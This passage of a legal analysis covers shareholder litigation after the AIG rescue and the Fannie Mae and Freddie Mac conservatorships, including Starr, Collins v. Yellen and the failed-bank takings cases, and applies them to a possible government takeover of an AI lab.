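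A week after Wheeler's ruling, the Supreme Court gave shareholders a new argument. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it considered a rule that made raisin handlers set aside part of the crop for the government. The government argued that the program raised raisin prices and that this benefit should reduce what it owed. The Court called this argument hypothetical and held that compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking.

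The Harvard comment on the AIG ruling, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, argued that Starr could rely on this, and would then have to prove only what AIG's stock was selling for, not what would have happened without the loan. The comment predicted that the government would answer that *Horne* involved physical goods, or that the loan fell within an exception that lets courts subtract some benefits from compensation.

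Another weakness of the comparison is that raisins would have had a market price without the program, but AIG's stock might not have had one without the loan. *Cors* remains a problem for shareholders, because the market price they would claim included value that the loan had created.

Wheeler was worried about the consequences of his own ruling. Whenever the government saves a company from bankruptcy with an emergency loan, he wrote, it can "impose whatever terms it wishes without fear of reprisal". He had read a right to repayment into Section 13(3) to prevent this, but if damages were zero, the government would pay nothing even when shareholders won their claim. He left the problem "for another day".

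During closing arguments, the government's lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, responded to Starr's complaint that the loan terms were punitive by telling Wheeler that if the Federal Reserve had wanted to harm AIG, "all it had to do was nothing". That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the rescue as a whole hurt shareholders, but it does not explain why a lender should keep what it charged illegally. The argument also applies only to companies that would otherwise have failed, so the owners of a healthy AI lab would be in a better position on this point if the government took it over.

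### Giving back what the government received

Some critics think Wheeler should not have calculated a loss at all. In an ordinary exaction case, the government pays back the money it collected. The payer lost the same amount the government gained, so the court doesn't have to work out what would otherwise have happened. In 2026, for example, a trade court judge ordered refunds to every company that had paid tariffs later ruled illegal, although the government has appealed, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Trump administration invokes birthright citizenship Supreme Court case in appeal*.

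AIG's case was harder because the government had taken stock and sold all of it before the trial. Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr*, an essay written after the appeal, argues for restitution, meaning that when the government has sold property it took illegally, it should hand over the proceeds, "not as damages, but in lieu of the property itself". On this view, it makes no difference that AIG would have failed without help, because the shareholders' property in September 2008 included the chance that AIG would recover, and the government took most of that chance and profited from it.

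Wheeler's choice of precedents supports this criticism. The cases he cited for the owner's-loss rule concerned just compensation for takings, and he used that measure of damages even though he had rejected Starr's takings claim. The Harvard comment still considered his approach "not unreasonable". Courts treat takings and illegal exaction claims as closely related, and there is little precedent on what to pay when the government cannot return the property.

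Wheeler also ignored the government's profits because Starr had not asked for them. Starr sought the value of the stake in September 2008, possibly because that was the larger amount. Wheeler noted that Starr's claim was "not based upon any disgorgement" of what the government had earned by selling the stock.

The two courts gave different figures for how much the government earned. Wheeler used $22.7 billion, which he called a profit in one place and revenue from selling the stock in others. Prost and Wallach put the gain at no less than $17.6 billion, from selling more than 562 million common shares in 2011 and 2012. The $6.7 billion in interest and fees on the loan does not explain the gap, since adding it to the lower figure gives more than $24 billion.

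The higher figure probably covers the whole rescue. In December 2012 the Treasury announced a combined return of $22.7 billion for itself and the Federal Reserve on all their support for AIG, including later aid that Starr did not challenge. For the disputed stock alone, $17.6 billion is the safer figure. Starr International described this sum as the sale proceeds, not the gain, but the government paid so little for the stock that the two are almost identical. Restitution would therefore have given shareholders about half of what Starr sought.

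AIG repaid the loan with interest and fees, so the public received a return for lending even without the government's stake in AIG. If Wheeler was right about the law, the stake was an extra charge that the Federal Reserve had no power to impose. Compensating shareholders for it would then not necessarily be a windfall, even though AIG recovered with public money.

Restitution also raises the question of who should get the money. Property is normally returned to whoever handed it over, and AIG, not its shareholders, had issued the new stock to the government.

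## The AIG appeal: the claim belonged to the company

The Federal Circuit decided the AIG case on this question of who should get the money, ruling on May 9, 2017, that any claim over the government's 79.9 percent stake belonged to AIG, not to Starr and the other shareholders. The court therefore vacated Wheeler's exaction ruling and ordered the equity claims dismissed, without deciding whether the stake was lawful or what the government would have owed for it.

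The government raised this objection early, and Wheeler rejected it in 2012 on the basis of Starr's complaint alone. In 2013 he refused to let the government appeal immediately, partly because he wanted a "full evidentiary record" on the issue, but he did not return to it after the trial. The shareholders therefore litigated for more than five years before the appeals court held that the claims belonged to AIG.

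### Why the loss was AIG's

Federal courts generally do not let people sue over a violation of someone else's rights, even if it harmed them. Federal law governs whether a shareholder's federal claim belongs to the shareholder or the company, but courts usually adopt the rule of the state where the company is incorporated, because investors buy shares expecting that state's law to apply. Prost therefore used Delaware's *Tooley* test, under which the answer depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery.

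Her answer to both questions was AIG. To prove a loss, the shareholders had to show that AIG had paid too much for its loan, or that the government had no right to demand the stock. On either theory, AIG had given up something it should have kept, and this lowered the value of each share. A payment to AIG would restore that value.

Starr had weakened its own position by telling the Claims Court, when it sought to certify a class action, that the takeover affected all common stock "on a ratable basis, share for share". A class action depends on that kind of shared injury, but here it made the injury look like the company's. Equal injury did not settle the matter, because Delaware courts accept that a claim can be direct even when every shareholder suffers equally. The most important problem was that Starr could not describe its own loss without first describing AIG's.

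Prost rejected Starr's comparison with a seizure of existing shares for a similar reason, which was that it assumed the individual injury Starr had to prove. Starr complained that this put form over substance, and the complaint had some merit as a matter of economics.

The best defense of the rule is that other people besides shareholders have an interest in a company's claims. The government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Readler and colleagues, February 2018) pointed out that money paid directly to shareholders bypasses the company, which then has less to run its business and pay its creditors.

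But if AIG had sued in 2013 and won, most of the benefit would have gone to people who had lost nothing in 2008. New investors held the more than 562 million shares that the government had sold by the end of 2012, while pre-rescue shareholders, and anyone who had bought from them, held only about 150 million.

### The exception for controlling shareholders

Starr relied mainly on an exception that Delaware's Supreme Court had recognized in *Gentile v. Rossette* (2006). The exception applied when a controlling shareholder made the company issue it too many shares for too little in return, which raised that shareholder's percentage and lowered everyone else's. The claim then had a "dual nature", meaning it belonged to both the company and the minority shareholders.

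Suppose a company is worth $1,000 and has 100 shares, 60 of them held by one owner. That owner makes the company issue 100 new shares to it for free, so the value of each share falls from $10 to $5. The controlling owner's 160 shares are now worth $800, up from $600. The minority's 40 shares are worth $200, down from $400, and the $200 they lost has gone to the controlling owner.

The government owned no controlling stake in AIG when it negotiated the rescue. Starr argued that the government had control anyway, because it was the only lender left and could dictate terms. Prost assumed that the government had this leverage but held that it was not enough. The exception existed to stop people who owe duties to shareholders from abusing their position. It covered majority shareholders, insider directors and anyone who actually directed the company's affairs. An outside lender owes the borrower's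 shareholders no such duties, even if it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

This is persuasive for September 16, when AIG's board accepted the loan, but less so for September 22, when AIG signed the credit agreement. Prost left in place Wheeler's finding that the government had no binding right to any equity until that agreement. By then the government had replaced AIG's chief executive. Starr International told the Supreme Court that officials and their advisers had arrived on the evening of September 16 and taken over AIG's operations, and that the government had then in effect negotiated the final terms with itself. Prost dealt with actual control in one sentence, saying that Starr had not sufficiently shown it. She added that the government might have the necessary control in some other case.

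In 2012, Wheeler had thought the government was "sufficiently analogous" to a controlling shareholder because the Fifth Amendment already obliged it to pay for any property it took. Starr did not expressly defend this comparison on appeal, and Prost saw no reason to accept it.

Starr also sued the New York Fed in a separate case in New York, accusing it of violating the duties that a controlling shareholder owes under Delaware law. The judge dismissed the case in November 2012, and an appeals court affirmed in 2014. According to the law firm Steptoe, the judge held that federal law overrode any such duties because they would conflict with the New York Fed's job of stabilizing the economy. This left shareholders in a difficult position, because they needed to show in the other case that the government owed them the same duties that the New York court said state law could not impose on a federal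 rescuer.

### Votes, the Constitution and punishment

Among its other arguments for a claim of its own, Starr cited *Alleghany Corp. v. Breswick & Co.* (1957), in which the Supreme Court let minority shareholders challenge an agency's approval of new preferred stock because the stock would dilute their holdings. But in that case, as Francisco and colleagues recounted, two controlling shareholders were swapping preferred stock worth $33 million for new stock worth $48 million. The minority was in conflict with the people running the company, and nothing suggested that the company had lost money. Starr, by contrast, said the government had injured both AIG and its shareholders.

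Starr also argued that the government had deprived common shareholders of a vote by switching from warrants to preferred stock. Wheeler's finding that the government meant to avoid a vote was one of Starr's better facts. However, Prost ruled that Starr had waived the argument by not seeking separate relief for the lost vote. Starr's experts had valued the stock, not the right to block the deal. Prost also doubted that the shareholders were united enough to have blocked the deal, and she noted that under Delaware law, losing a vote no longer automatically gives shareholders a direct claim.

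The government has accepted that some voting claims are direct. Francisco and colleagues gave the right to vote at an annual meeting as an example of a right belonging to the shareholder. An AI lab's investors might therefore do better than Starr if they held a specific right to veto new shares and sued over its loss. They would still have to show what the veto was worth, and that the government, not just the lab, was liable for overriding it.

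Starr also argued that the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause created a "special relationship" between the government and AIG's shareholders. Prost replied that even if the clause created a duty, Starr had not shown why the government would owe it to the shareholders instead of to the company that issued the stock. She cited *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), in which the company said the government had deprived shareholders of their stock's value, but the Federal Circuit held that a shareholder had no takings claim separate from the corporation's. The Constitution protects shares as property, but a shareholder whose shares lose value because the government took something from the company generally has to rely on the company to sue.

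Finally, Starr said officials had set out to punish AIG's shareholders. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, testified that the equity term "did indeed punish the shareholders", though he said he did not mean this vindictively and that shareholders are supposed to bear the losses when a company fails. Prost thought the officials' motives did not affect who owned the claim, and noted that Wheeler had never found that the government wanted to punish shareholders directly. Starr International later told the Supreme Court that Wheeler had "expressly found" this, but the words it quoted came from a passage in Prost's opinion describing testimony.

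### Judge Wallach's separate opinion

Judge Wallach agreed that the shareholders could not sue, but he thought the Constitution itself barred them. The Constitution limits federal courts to plaintiffs with a concrete injury that affects them "in a personal and individual way". Starr had said that every AIG shareholder suffered in proportion to their holdings, so Wallach considered Starr's injury only an indirect result of AIG's. Prost answered that many people can share an injury and still each suffer it individually, and that the takeover had affected AIG's shareholders in a way it had not affected the general public.

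Her answer seems right, since otherwise a loss shared by many people could leave nobody able to sue. The disagreement also matters because Congress can override a judge-made rule about who may sue, but not the constitutional minimum. Under Prost's approach, a law authorizing the government to take over AI labs could probably also let shareholders sue for dilution, but under Wallach's it might not be able to.

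Wallach was more favorable to shareholders in accepting that shares and voting power are property under Delaware law and that the Claims Court could hear a takings claim over the 562 million shares. He would still have dismissed that claim because Starr had not itself suffered the injury needed to bring it.

### AIG's board refuses to sue

If the claim belonged to AIG, its directors could have brought it. But when Starr sued in November 2011, the government still held most of AIG's votes, and the trustees in charge of the government's stock had appointed eight of the twelve directors. Starr said it would be futile to ask such a board to sue the government. When directors cannot decide impartially, Delaware law lets shareholders sue on the company's behalf without asking them first.

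Over the next year the government sold down its stake. Starr then agreed with AIG to make a formal demand, while reserving the right to argue later that the demand was unnecessary. It sent the demand on September 21, 2012, asking the board to sue or to let Starr sue on AIG's behalf.

The board took the request seriously. The refusal letter attached to AIG's *Form 8-K* (2013) describes 184 pages of briefs from Starr and the government and a meeting on January 9, 2013, where lawyers for both sides spoke. The board's own lawyers put Starr's chance of winning at no more than 20 percent, give or take five points. Directors also worried about AIG's reputation, since the company was running a "Thank You America" advertising campaign about having repaid its rescuers. A state insurance regulator called during the meeting to urge AIG to stay out of the suit. The directors voted unanimously to refuse,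 then did so again without the three who had served in September 2008.

The rescue contract gave AIG's directors another reason not to sue. AIG had promised to cover the government's legal costs and any judgment against it over the deal, so if AIG had won, it might have had to hand the money back, though the lawyers thought that contract terms or public policy might limit this promise. Under another clause, AIG would owe the same value in some other form if the right to the 79.9 percent stake turned out to be invalid. The government could ask an AI lab to sign similar terms, which would discourage even a fully independent board from suing.

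The directors also faced political pressure. A lawyer for the Treasury warned them that joining the suit might bring "another wave of congressional investigations" in which they could have to testify. Newspapers and politicians attacked AIG merely for considering the demand, which Delaware law required it to do. One article suggested charging the company with treason.

Starr challenged the refusal and lost. In *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA*, Wheeler (2013) held that by making a demand at all, Starr had conceded that the directors could decide impartially, regardless of what it had agreed with AIG. He then applied the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. A refusal stands unless the shareholder gives specific reasons to doubt that presumption or the decision has no rational business purpose.

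Starr argued that two of the three law firms advising on the demand had also advised AIG or its board during the rescue and would want to defend their old advice. Wheeler saw no conflict, because Starr was accusing the government of wrongdoing, not the directors or their lawyers. He said the Treasury lawyer's threatening statements troubled him, and he doubted that anyone could estimate Starr's chances so precisely before a trial. But he found the board's review rigorous and its decision reasonable, and he dismissed the derivative claims. Starr never appealed that ruling.

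The dismissal mattered less in 2013 than it does now, because Wheeler had already ruled that the claims over the 79.9 percent stake were both direct and derivative. The directors therefore knew that Starr would continue suing for the shareholders whatever they decided, and Starr could give up the derivative claims and still go to trial on the same events. When the Federal Circuit rejected the direct claims in 2017, nobody else was in a position to sue, because AIG had declined and the six-year limit on its own claim would normally have run out in 2014.

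### The attempt to reach the Supreme Court

In October 2017, Starr International asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It relied mainly on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), in which the Court had questioned whether federal judges may turn away cases for "prudential" reasons, which judges have adopted out of caution and the Constitution does not require. The Court had not decided whether this criticism covered the rule against suing over someone else's rights. Starr argued that it did, and that five other federal appeals courts had begun to doubt such prudential rules.

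The petition added that such a rule made even less sense in the Claims Court, which Congress set up specifically to hear money claims against the government. It also objected that Delaware law had kept shareholders from enforcing a federal constitutional right. If the ruling stood, it said, one of the largest government seizures of private property in history would "effectively escape judicial review".

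Francisco and colleagues replied that Starr had not cited *Lexmark* in the appeals court. They argued that none of the five appeals court decisions involved shareholders, and that *Lexmark* had changed only the label courts put on some of these rules. Whatever the label, they said, a claim over a company's dealings with the government belonged to the company. They added that if Starr was right, any unhappy shareholder could sue over a government contract that the company wanted to keep.

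They also said the rescue had escaped review only because AIG chose not to sue. If Starr thought the promise to cover the government's costs was improper, it could have demanded that AIG challenge the promise, and then gone to court if AIG refused.

The government had the better argument on *Lexmark*, since a new label would not have turned AIG's claim into Starr's. Its answer about judicial review is weaker because the government assumed that a company can decide freely whether to sue. But AIG's directors had to consider a contract that might make the company repay anything it won, as well as warnings from the defendant's lawyer.

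The Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal on March 26, 2018, without comment, Carrier Management reported. The refusal left the Federal Circuit's ruling in force but did not endorse it. The Claims Court would have to follow that ruling if an AI lab's shareholders brought a similar case.

### Delaware ends the exception

The exception Starr had relied on lasted only three more years. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* (2021), minority investors in TerraForm Power sued its controlling shareholder, Brookfield. TerraForm had sold Brookfield new shares to pay for an acquisition, and the investors said the price was too low. The sale raised Brookfield's stake from 51 percent to more than 65 percent, according to JD Supra's *Brookfield Asset Mgmt., Inc. v. Rosson*.

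These facts fitted *Gentile* much better than AIG's did, because Brookfield already controlled the company. The court still ruled against the investors and unanimously overturned *Gentile*. As Business Law Today's *Delaware Supreme Court Overturns Gentile v. Rosette* explains, the exception had always been hard to reconcile with the *Tooley* test. The usual rule, that a claim over shares sold too cheaply belongs to the company, now applies even when the buyer controls the company.

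The change could matter a great deal if the government took over an AI lab in stages, first buying a majority of the shares and then making the lab issue it more at a low price. In 2017 the other investors could have argued that the second step gave them a direct claim because the government was already a controlling shareholder. The government had conceded a similar point about AIG's reverse stock split, so the courts considered that claim on its merits. Since *Brookfield*, it would have little reason to make such a concession for a claim about dilution.

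Investors may have a direct claim against the lab's directors if the directors hand over control of the company. Midpage's digest of *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* (2021) cites a 1986 decision, *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*, for claims of this kind. But that suit would be against the directors who agreed to the deal, so it would not recover money from the government.

Investors seeking to recover from the government for dilution would usually have to sue on the lab's behalf, so it would matter much more whether they first had to ask its board to sue. Montgomery McCracken's *Delaware Supreme Court Announces Key Changes to Standing Doctrines* (2021) reported that three days after *Brookfield*, the same court adopted a single new test for when shareholders may skip that step. If government appointees still ran the lab, its investors would have good reason to argue that asking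 the board was futile and, given Starr's experience, to avoid asking first.

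## The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rescue and the suits to undo it

AIG's shareholders could argue that no law allowed the government to take over their company, and a trial judge agreed. The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a harder case. The government took control of the two companies in September 2008, less than two months after Congress passed a law that authorized it to do so and barred courts from interfering.

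Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to make home loans easier to get. Both later became for-profit companies with publicly traded shares, but they kept their federal charters and public purpose. They buy mortgages from lenders and bundle them into securities, which they sell to investors. A lender that sells a mortgage gets its money back right away and can lend it to another home buyer.

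By 2007 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's mortgage portfolios were worth about $5 trillion, almost half of the national mortgage market, according to the Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Then the housing market collapsed. The companies lost $108 billion in 2008, more than the $95 billion they had earned in the previous 37 years, according to the government's brief in a later case, *Owl Creek Asia I v. United States*. They were still solvent when the government stepped in, but they could no longer raise money from private investors.

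### What the 2008 law allowed

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 created the FHFA to regulate the companies, under a single director whom the president could remove only "for cause". If a company met certain criteria, such as tests of financial risk, the director could put it under the FHFA's control, with the agency acting either as a receiver, which liquidates a company, or as a conservator, which tries to restore it to health.

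As conservator, the FHFA took over the powers of the company's directors and officers, along with the shareholders' rights and powers "with respect to the regulated entity" and its assets. It could run the business, sell assets without anyone's consent, and take any authorized action it judged to be in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". Courts later decided the shareholders' main claim based on the phrase "or the Agency".

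Under the act, no court could take "any action to restrain or affect" the FHFA's exercise of its powers as conservator. The company itself could ask a court to remove the conservator, but only within 30 days of the appointment. Both boards had consented to the conservatorships, which made a challenge unlikely. The shareholders who sued years later challenged one of the FHFA's decisions as conservator, not its appointment.

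The act also let the Treasury buy the companies' stock until the end of 2009 if the department determined that the purchases would help the markets and protect taxpayers.

Congress had expressly authorized the FHFA to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Treasury to buy their shares. Officials had no such powers over AIG and had to rely on a lending law and the agreement of the company's board. The argument that won at the AIG trial was therefore much weaker in the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suits.

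### The Treasury's terms

On September 6, 2008, the FHFA's director put both companies into conservatorship. The next day the FHFA signed agreements with the Treasury on the companies' behalf, so government bodies negotiated both sides of the deal.

The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, which the company could draw on in any quarter when its liabilities exceeded its assets. In return, the Treasury received one million shares of a new senior preferred stock in each company, which gave it:

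- A liquidation preference, meaning the amount the Treasury would collect before any other shareholder if the company were liquidated. It started at $1 billion and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew.
- A cash dividend every quarter, at a yearly rate of 10 percent of that preference. If a company failed to pay in cash, the unpaid amount would be added to the preference, and the rate would rise to 12 percent until the company caught up.
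- Warrants to buy up to 79.9 percent of the company's common stock at a nominal price.
- A periodic fee for keeping the money available, which the Treasury had always waived by the time the *Collins* shareholders sued in 2016.

The companies also could not pay dividends to anyone else without the Treasury's consent.

The 79.9 percent figure matched the government's stake in AIG. The Treasury had less need for voting stock in Fannie and Freddie, because the FHFA already held their shareholders' powers.

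In May 2009 the Treasury doubled its commitment from $100 billion to $200 billion per company, and that December it agreed to provide whatever the companies needed through 2012. By June 30, 2012, they had drawn $187.5 billion, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (2017). They had used about $26 billion of this to pay the Treasury its dividends.

Including the initial $1 billion per company, the Treasury's combined preference was $189.5 billion, and the dividend on it was about $19 billion a year.

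### How the net worth sweep worked

On August 17, 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury amended the agreements for the third time. They replaced the 10 percent dividend with the "net worth sweep," which required each company to pay the Treasury any net worth (assets minus liabilities) above a small reserve. The reserve started at $3 billion per company and was supposed to shrink to zero by 2018.

Leaving the reserve aside, suppose the Treasury has a $100 billion preference in a company that starts the quarter with a net worth of zero. The old dividend is $2.5 billion a quarter, however well or badly the company does.

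| Company's result for the quarter | Under the old dividend | Under the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $10 billion | Pays $2.5 billion and keeps $7.5 billion | Pays $10 billion and keeps nothing |
| Earns $1 billion | Pays $2.5 billion, of which it draws $1.5 billion from the Treasury | Pays $1 billion and draws nothing |
| Loses $1 billion | Pays $2.5 billion and draws $3.5 billion to cover both the loss and the dividend | Pays nothing and draws $1 billion to cover the loss |

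Under the old terms, if the company earns only $1 billion in a quarter, its draw raises the Treasury's preference to $101.5 billion, which adds $37.5 million to the next quarter's dividend. The sweep prevents this increase. The company does better under the sweep in any quarter when it earns less than $2.5 billion, and the Treasury does better when the company earns more.

Dividends did not reduce the Treasury's preference under either formula. If a company paid $10 billion every quarter for ten years, the Treasury would have received $400 billion and would still be entitled to the first $100 billion in a liquidation.

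The companies had some very good quarters almost at once. They paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013, more than $40 billion in 2014, $15.8 billion in 2015 and almost $15 billion in 2016. The total was about $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old dividend formula. All of the extra came in the first two years. In 2015, the old formula would have required $19 billion, more than the companies paid.

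By the end of 2016, the Treasury had received more from the sweep alone than the companies had drawn before the sweep began.

### Why the government changed the dividend

The government said it made the change because the companies were drawing money from the Treasury just to pay it back. In almost every quarter before the change, they could not cover the dividend without doing so. The cap on the Treasury's commitment was due to return at the end of 2012, and the Treasury's authority to buy more stock had expired in 2009, so further draws for dividends might eventually have used up the money meant to protect the companies from losses. Both companies had warned in securities filings that they did not expect to earn enough to pay the dividend over the long term, and the credit rating agency Moody's took a similar view.

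Shareholders believed that officials had seen profits coming back and wanted them for the Treasury. Neither company had needed a draw in the second quarter of 2012. In July and August, Fannie Mae had shown officials projections that the two companies would need less than $9 billion in further draws to pay the dividend through 2022.

The shareholders also cited evidence that officials knew about a possible windfall from deferred tax assets, which are largely past losses that a company can use to lower its future taxes. A company writes these assets down when it does not expect taxable profits and writes them back up when profits return, so its net worth can jump in a single quarter. The title of the Treasury's press release also supported the shareholders' case, because "Further Steps to Expedite Wind Down" of the two companies sounded more like a plan to close them than to save them.

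Both accounts could be true. The sweep did stop the circular payments that officials described, but a dividend limited to what a company could afford would have stopped them too, without taking every dollar above 10 percent. The FHFA and the Treasury agreed to such a formula in January 2021, setting future dividends at the lesser of 10 percent of the preference and the company's latest quarterly gain in net worth.

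However, a formula like that would have cost the Treasury part of its dividend in bad quarters and given it nothing in return, and nobody could be sure in 2012 how many good quarters there would be. The sweep at least traded smaller dividends in bad quarters for larger ones in good quarters, although the Treasury seems to have had good reason to expect a net gain.

### Why courts would not undo the sweep

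In 2013 a group of hedge funds, mutual funds and insurance companies asked a federal court in Washington to declare the sweep invalid and stop it. They wanted court orders rather than damages, so they had to overcome the act's ban on restraining the conservator. The district court dismissed the case, and the investors appealed.

The D.C. Circuit held in 2017 that the ban applied as long as the FHFA was acting within its powers as conservator. It had reached the same conclusion about nearly identical wording in a 1989 law on failed banks. In one case under that law, preservationists could not stop a government receiver from selling a building, even though they said the sale would violate a historic preservation law.

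Two of the three judges then concluded that the sweep was within the FHFA's powers. They noted that Congress said the FHFA "may" preserve a company's assets and "may" restore it to soundness, but used "shall" for things it wanted to require. They found nothing in the act that obliged the FHFA to build up capital for shareholders or return the companies to private control. The investors had also accepted that the earlier agreements were lawful, and those agreements already allowed the Treasury to block dividends to everyone else.

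The judges added the investors' evidence about motive to the record but wrote that "allegations of motive are neither here nor there", because the act did not make the FHFA's powers depend on its reasons for using them. At the AIG trial, by contrast, officials' internal emails had helped the shareholders.

Suing the Treasury did not get around the ban either. The Treasury and the FHFA had signed the same contract, so an order against the Treasury would have undone the FHFA's decision as well.

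Judge Brown argued in dissent that the FHFA was in effect liquidating the companies without following the procedures the act required of a receiver. The majority replied that the companies had bought at least 11 million mortgages in the first four years of the sweep, which a business in liquidation does not do. Brown also objected that the majority's reading left no meaningful judicial review. The majority answered that shareholders could still bring constitutional claims or sue for damages for breach of contract, and it sent some of their contract claims back to the district court. Those claims led to the $812 million judgment.

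Other investors had more success at first. Three shareholders sued in Texas in 2016, and in 2019 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, revived their claim that the sweep exceeded the FHFA's authority. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision in June 2021, and all nine justices joined the section of Justice Alito's opinion that rejected the claim.

Alito asked more of the FHFA than the D.C. Circuit had. He accepted that a conservator's mission is rehabilitation and that its actions must be necessary to make the company sound. But the statute also let the FHFA act in the best interests of "the Agency". He read this to mean that it could rehabilitate a company in a way that was not best for the company, if doing so benefited the FHFA "and, by extension, the public it serves". He concluded that the FHFA had acted within its powers because it could reasonably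 have believed that protecting the Treasury's commitment would keep the mortgage market stable.

Alito acknowledged that the sweep "made certain" that the companies could never build up capital, pay back the Treasury and leave conservatorship. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of rehabilitation. He answered that the companies were not winding down, because they had kept operating "at full steam" in the mortgage market.

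The shareholders argued that the sweep made the Treasury's commitment less safe, because the companies were about to become profitable and could have built up reserves against future losses. Alito considered those profits speculative as of 2012. The companies had repeatedly failed to cover their dividends from 2009 to 2011, and he concluded that the FHFA could choose what it saw as the less risky course. The Court did not decide whether the sweep was a good business decision.

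The shareholders also said the companies could have stopped paying cash and let the Treasury's preference grow at 12 percent instead. The D.C. Circuit had treated this as an option the FHFA was free to reject. The Supreme Court thought the shareholders had misread the stock certificates, which required cash and imposed the 12 percent rate as a penalty. On that reading, the companies would still have owed cash and risked using up the Treasury's commitment to pay it.

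*Three Views of the Administrative State* (Nielson, 2021) quotes Justice Breyer's suggestion at oral argument that one could understand the shareholders as saying that they had bought into a partly private corporation and "then the government nationalized it". Breyer still joined the ruling against them on the statute, because the justices decided that Congress had authorized what the FHFA did.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI labs, with the aim of protecting national security rather than keeping the mortgage market stable. Investors could then undo an agency's decisions only by showing that it had exceeded its powers, and *Collins* suggests that this would be difficult if the law let the agency put the public's interest ahead of the company's. Investors would have to seek money instead. Without such a law, officials would be closer to the position they were in with AIG.

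### The director's protection from removal

The Texas shareholders also argued that the FHFA's structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its director. If the agency's leaders had no lawful authority, they said, the sweep was void and the Treasury had to return the money to the companies.

The government argued that the succession provision barred this claim because the FHFA had taken over the shareholders' right to bring it, so only the FHFA could challenge its own director's job protection. The Court disagreed because the provision transferred only the rights that people held as shareholders of the two companies, and the right to a properly structured government belongs to everyone. It also found that the shareholders had a concrete injury, because they alleged that the FHFA had transferred the value of their property to the Treasury.

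The shareholders then won on the constitutional question. A year earlier, the Court had struck down similar protection from removal for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another agency with a single head, and it saw no reason to treat the FHFA differently.

The shareholders won, but the Court still refused their request to cancel the sweep, because the officials who adopted it and carried it out had all been properly appointed. The unconstitutional restriction also did not cover the acting director who had agreed to the sweep in 2012, since the act protected only Senate-confirmed directors.

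The remaining question was whether shareholders had been harmed because the president could not freely remove the later, confirmed directors who kept the sweep in place. The Court did not rule out compensation for such harm and sent the question back to the lower courts. The claim was hard to prove, because shareholders would presumably have to show that a president free to replace the director would have done so, and that the replacement would have negotiated better terms with the Treasury.

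The shareholders' suit established that the president could control the agency that controlled their companies, and the ruling helped the White House sooner than it helped investors. Howe (2021) reported in *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants* that within an hour of the decision, an official indicated that President Biden would replace the FHFA's director, Mark Calabria.

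### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship for 18 years. The cash sweep ended in January 2021, when the FHFA and the Treasury suspended the dividend until the companies had built up enough capital, which the government expected to take years. Until then, the Treasury's liquidation preference in each company would rise by the amount that company's net worth grew.

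This was less generous to other shareholders than it sounds. If the company in the earlier example earns $10 billion under the 2021 terms, it keeps the money, but the Treasury's preference rises from $100 billion to $110 billion. The company is safer because it has more capital to absorb losses, but in a liquidation the Treasury would be entitled to the whole gain before other shareholders received anything.

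President Trump revived hopes of a sale in early June 2026 by suggesting that the two companies were worth a combined $1 trillion. Their shares jumped and then fell back. Bose George, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, stood by an estimate of $200 billion to $250 billion (The Real Deal, *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T*, 2026). Trump was still considering a public share offering (Wolak, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*, 2026). But analysts expected further delay because the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, was about to take on a second job as acting director of national intelligence (Martinez, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*, 2026).

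Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on October 20 that he imagined officials would take up the companies' ownership structure "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, whose firm had supported the shareholders in *Perry Capital*, urged the administration to end the conservatorships by the end of 2027 (McAlinden 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). In mid-November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus 2026) described the privatization effort as having collapsed.

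Even a sale might bring the old shareholders little. The Treasury's combined preference was about $190 billion in 2012 and has grown since, and the Treasury also received warrants for 79.9 percent of the common stock. If the companies are worth what George estimated, the preference alone could absorb most or all of their value unless the government gives up part of that claim.

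## The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac takings suits

In *Collins*, the Supreme Court decided that the FHFA had the power to adopt the net worth sweep. The decision left open whether the government owed compensation for what it collected, because a taking can be lawful and still require compensation. Shareholders had been litigating that question in the Claims Court since 2013. The Federal Circuit rejected their claims, partly for the reasons that defeated AIG's shareholders and partly because of a rule it had developed in the 1990s for failed banks.

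### The failed-bank cases

Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California lender, had federal deposit insurance, as the state required. Federal law let regulators take over an insured institution if, for example, unsafe practices had cost it a substantial part of its assets. In November 1989 regulators put Saratoga into conservatorship and occupied its offices. By June 1990 they had liquidated most of it.

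Saratoga's sole owner asked for compensation, relying on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982). In that case the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept cable television equipment on her building, because a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small or useful to the public. Seizing an entire savings institution looked like a much clearer taking.

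Judge Clevenger (1992) disagreed in *California Housing Securities, Inc. v. United States*. He called the right to exclude others the most valued of the rights that make up ownership. Saratoga had never fully held that right against the government, because it had accepted deposit insurance knowing that regulators could step in. The owner could argue in court that the grounds for a seizure did not exist, but it could not have expected payment for a justified one.

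Congress rewrote the seizure rules in 1989, six years after Saratoga began operating. Clevenger thought this made no difference, because the changes were mostly procedural and firms in a regulated industry should expect amendments.

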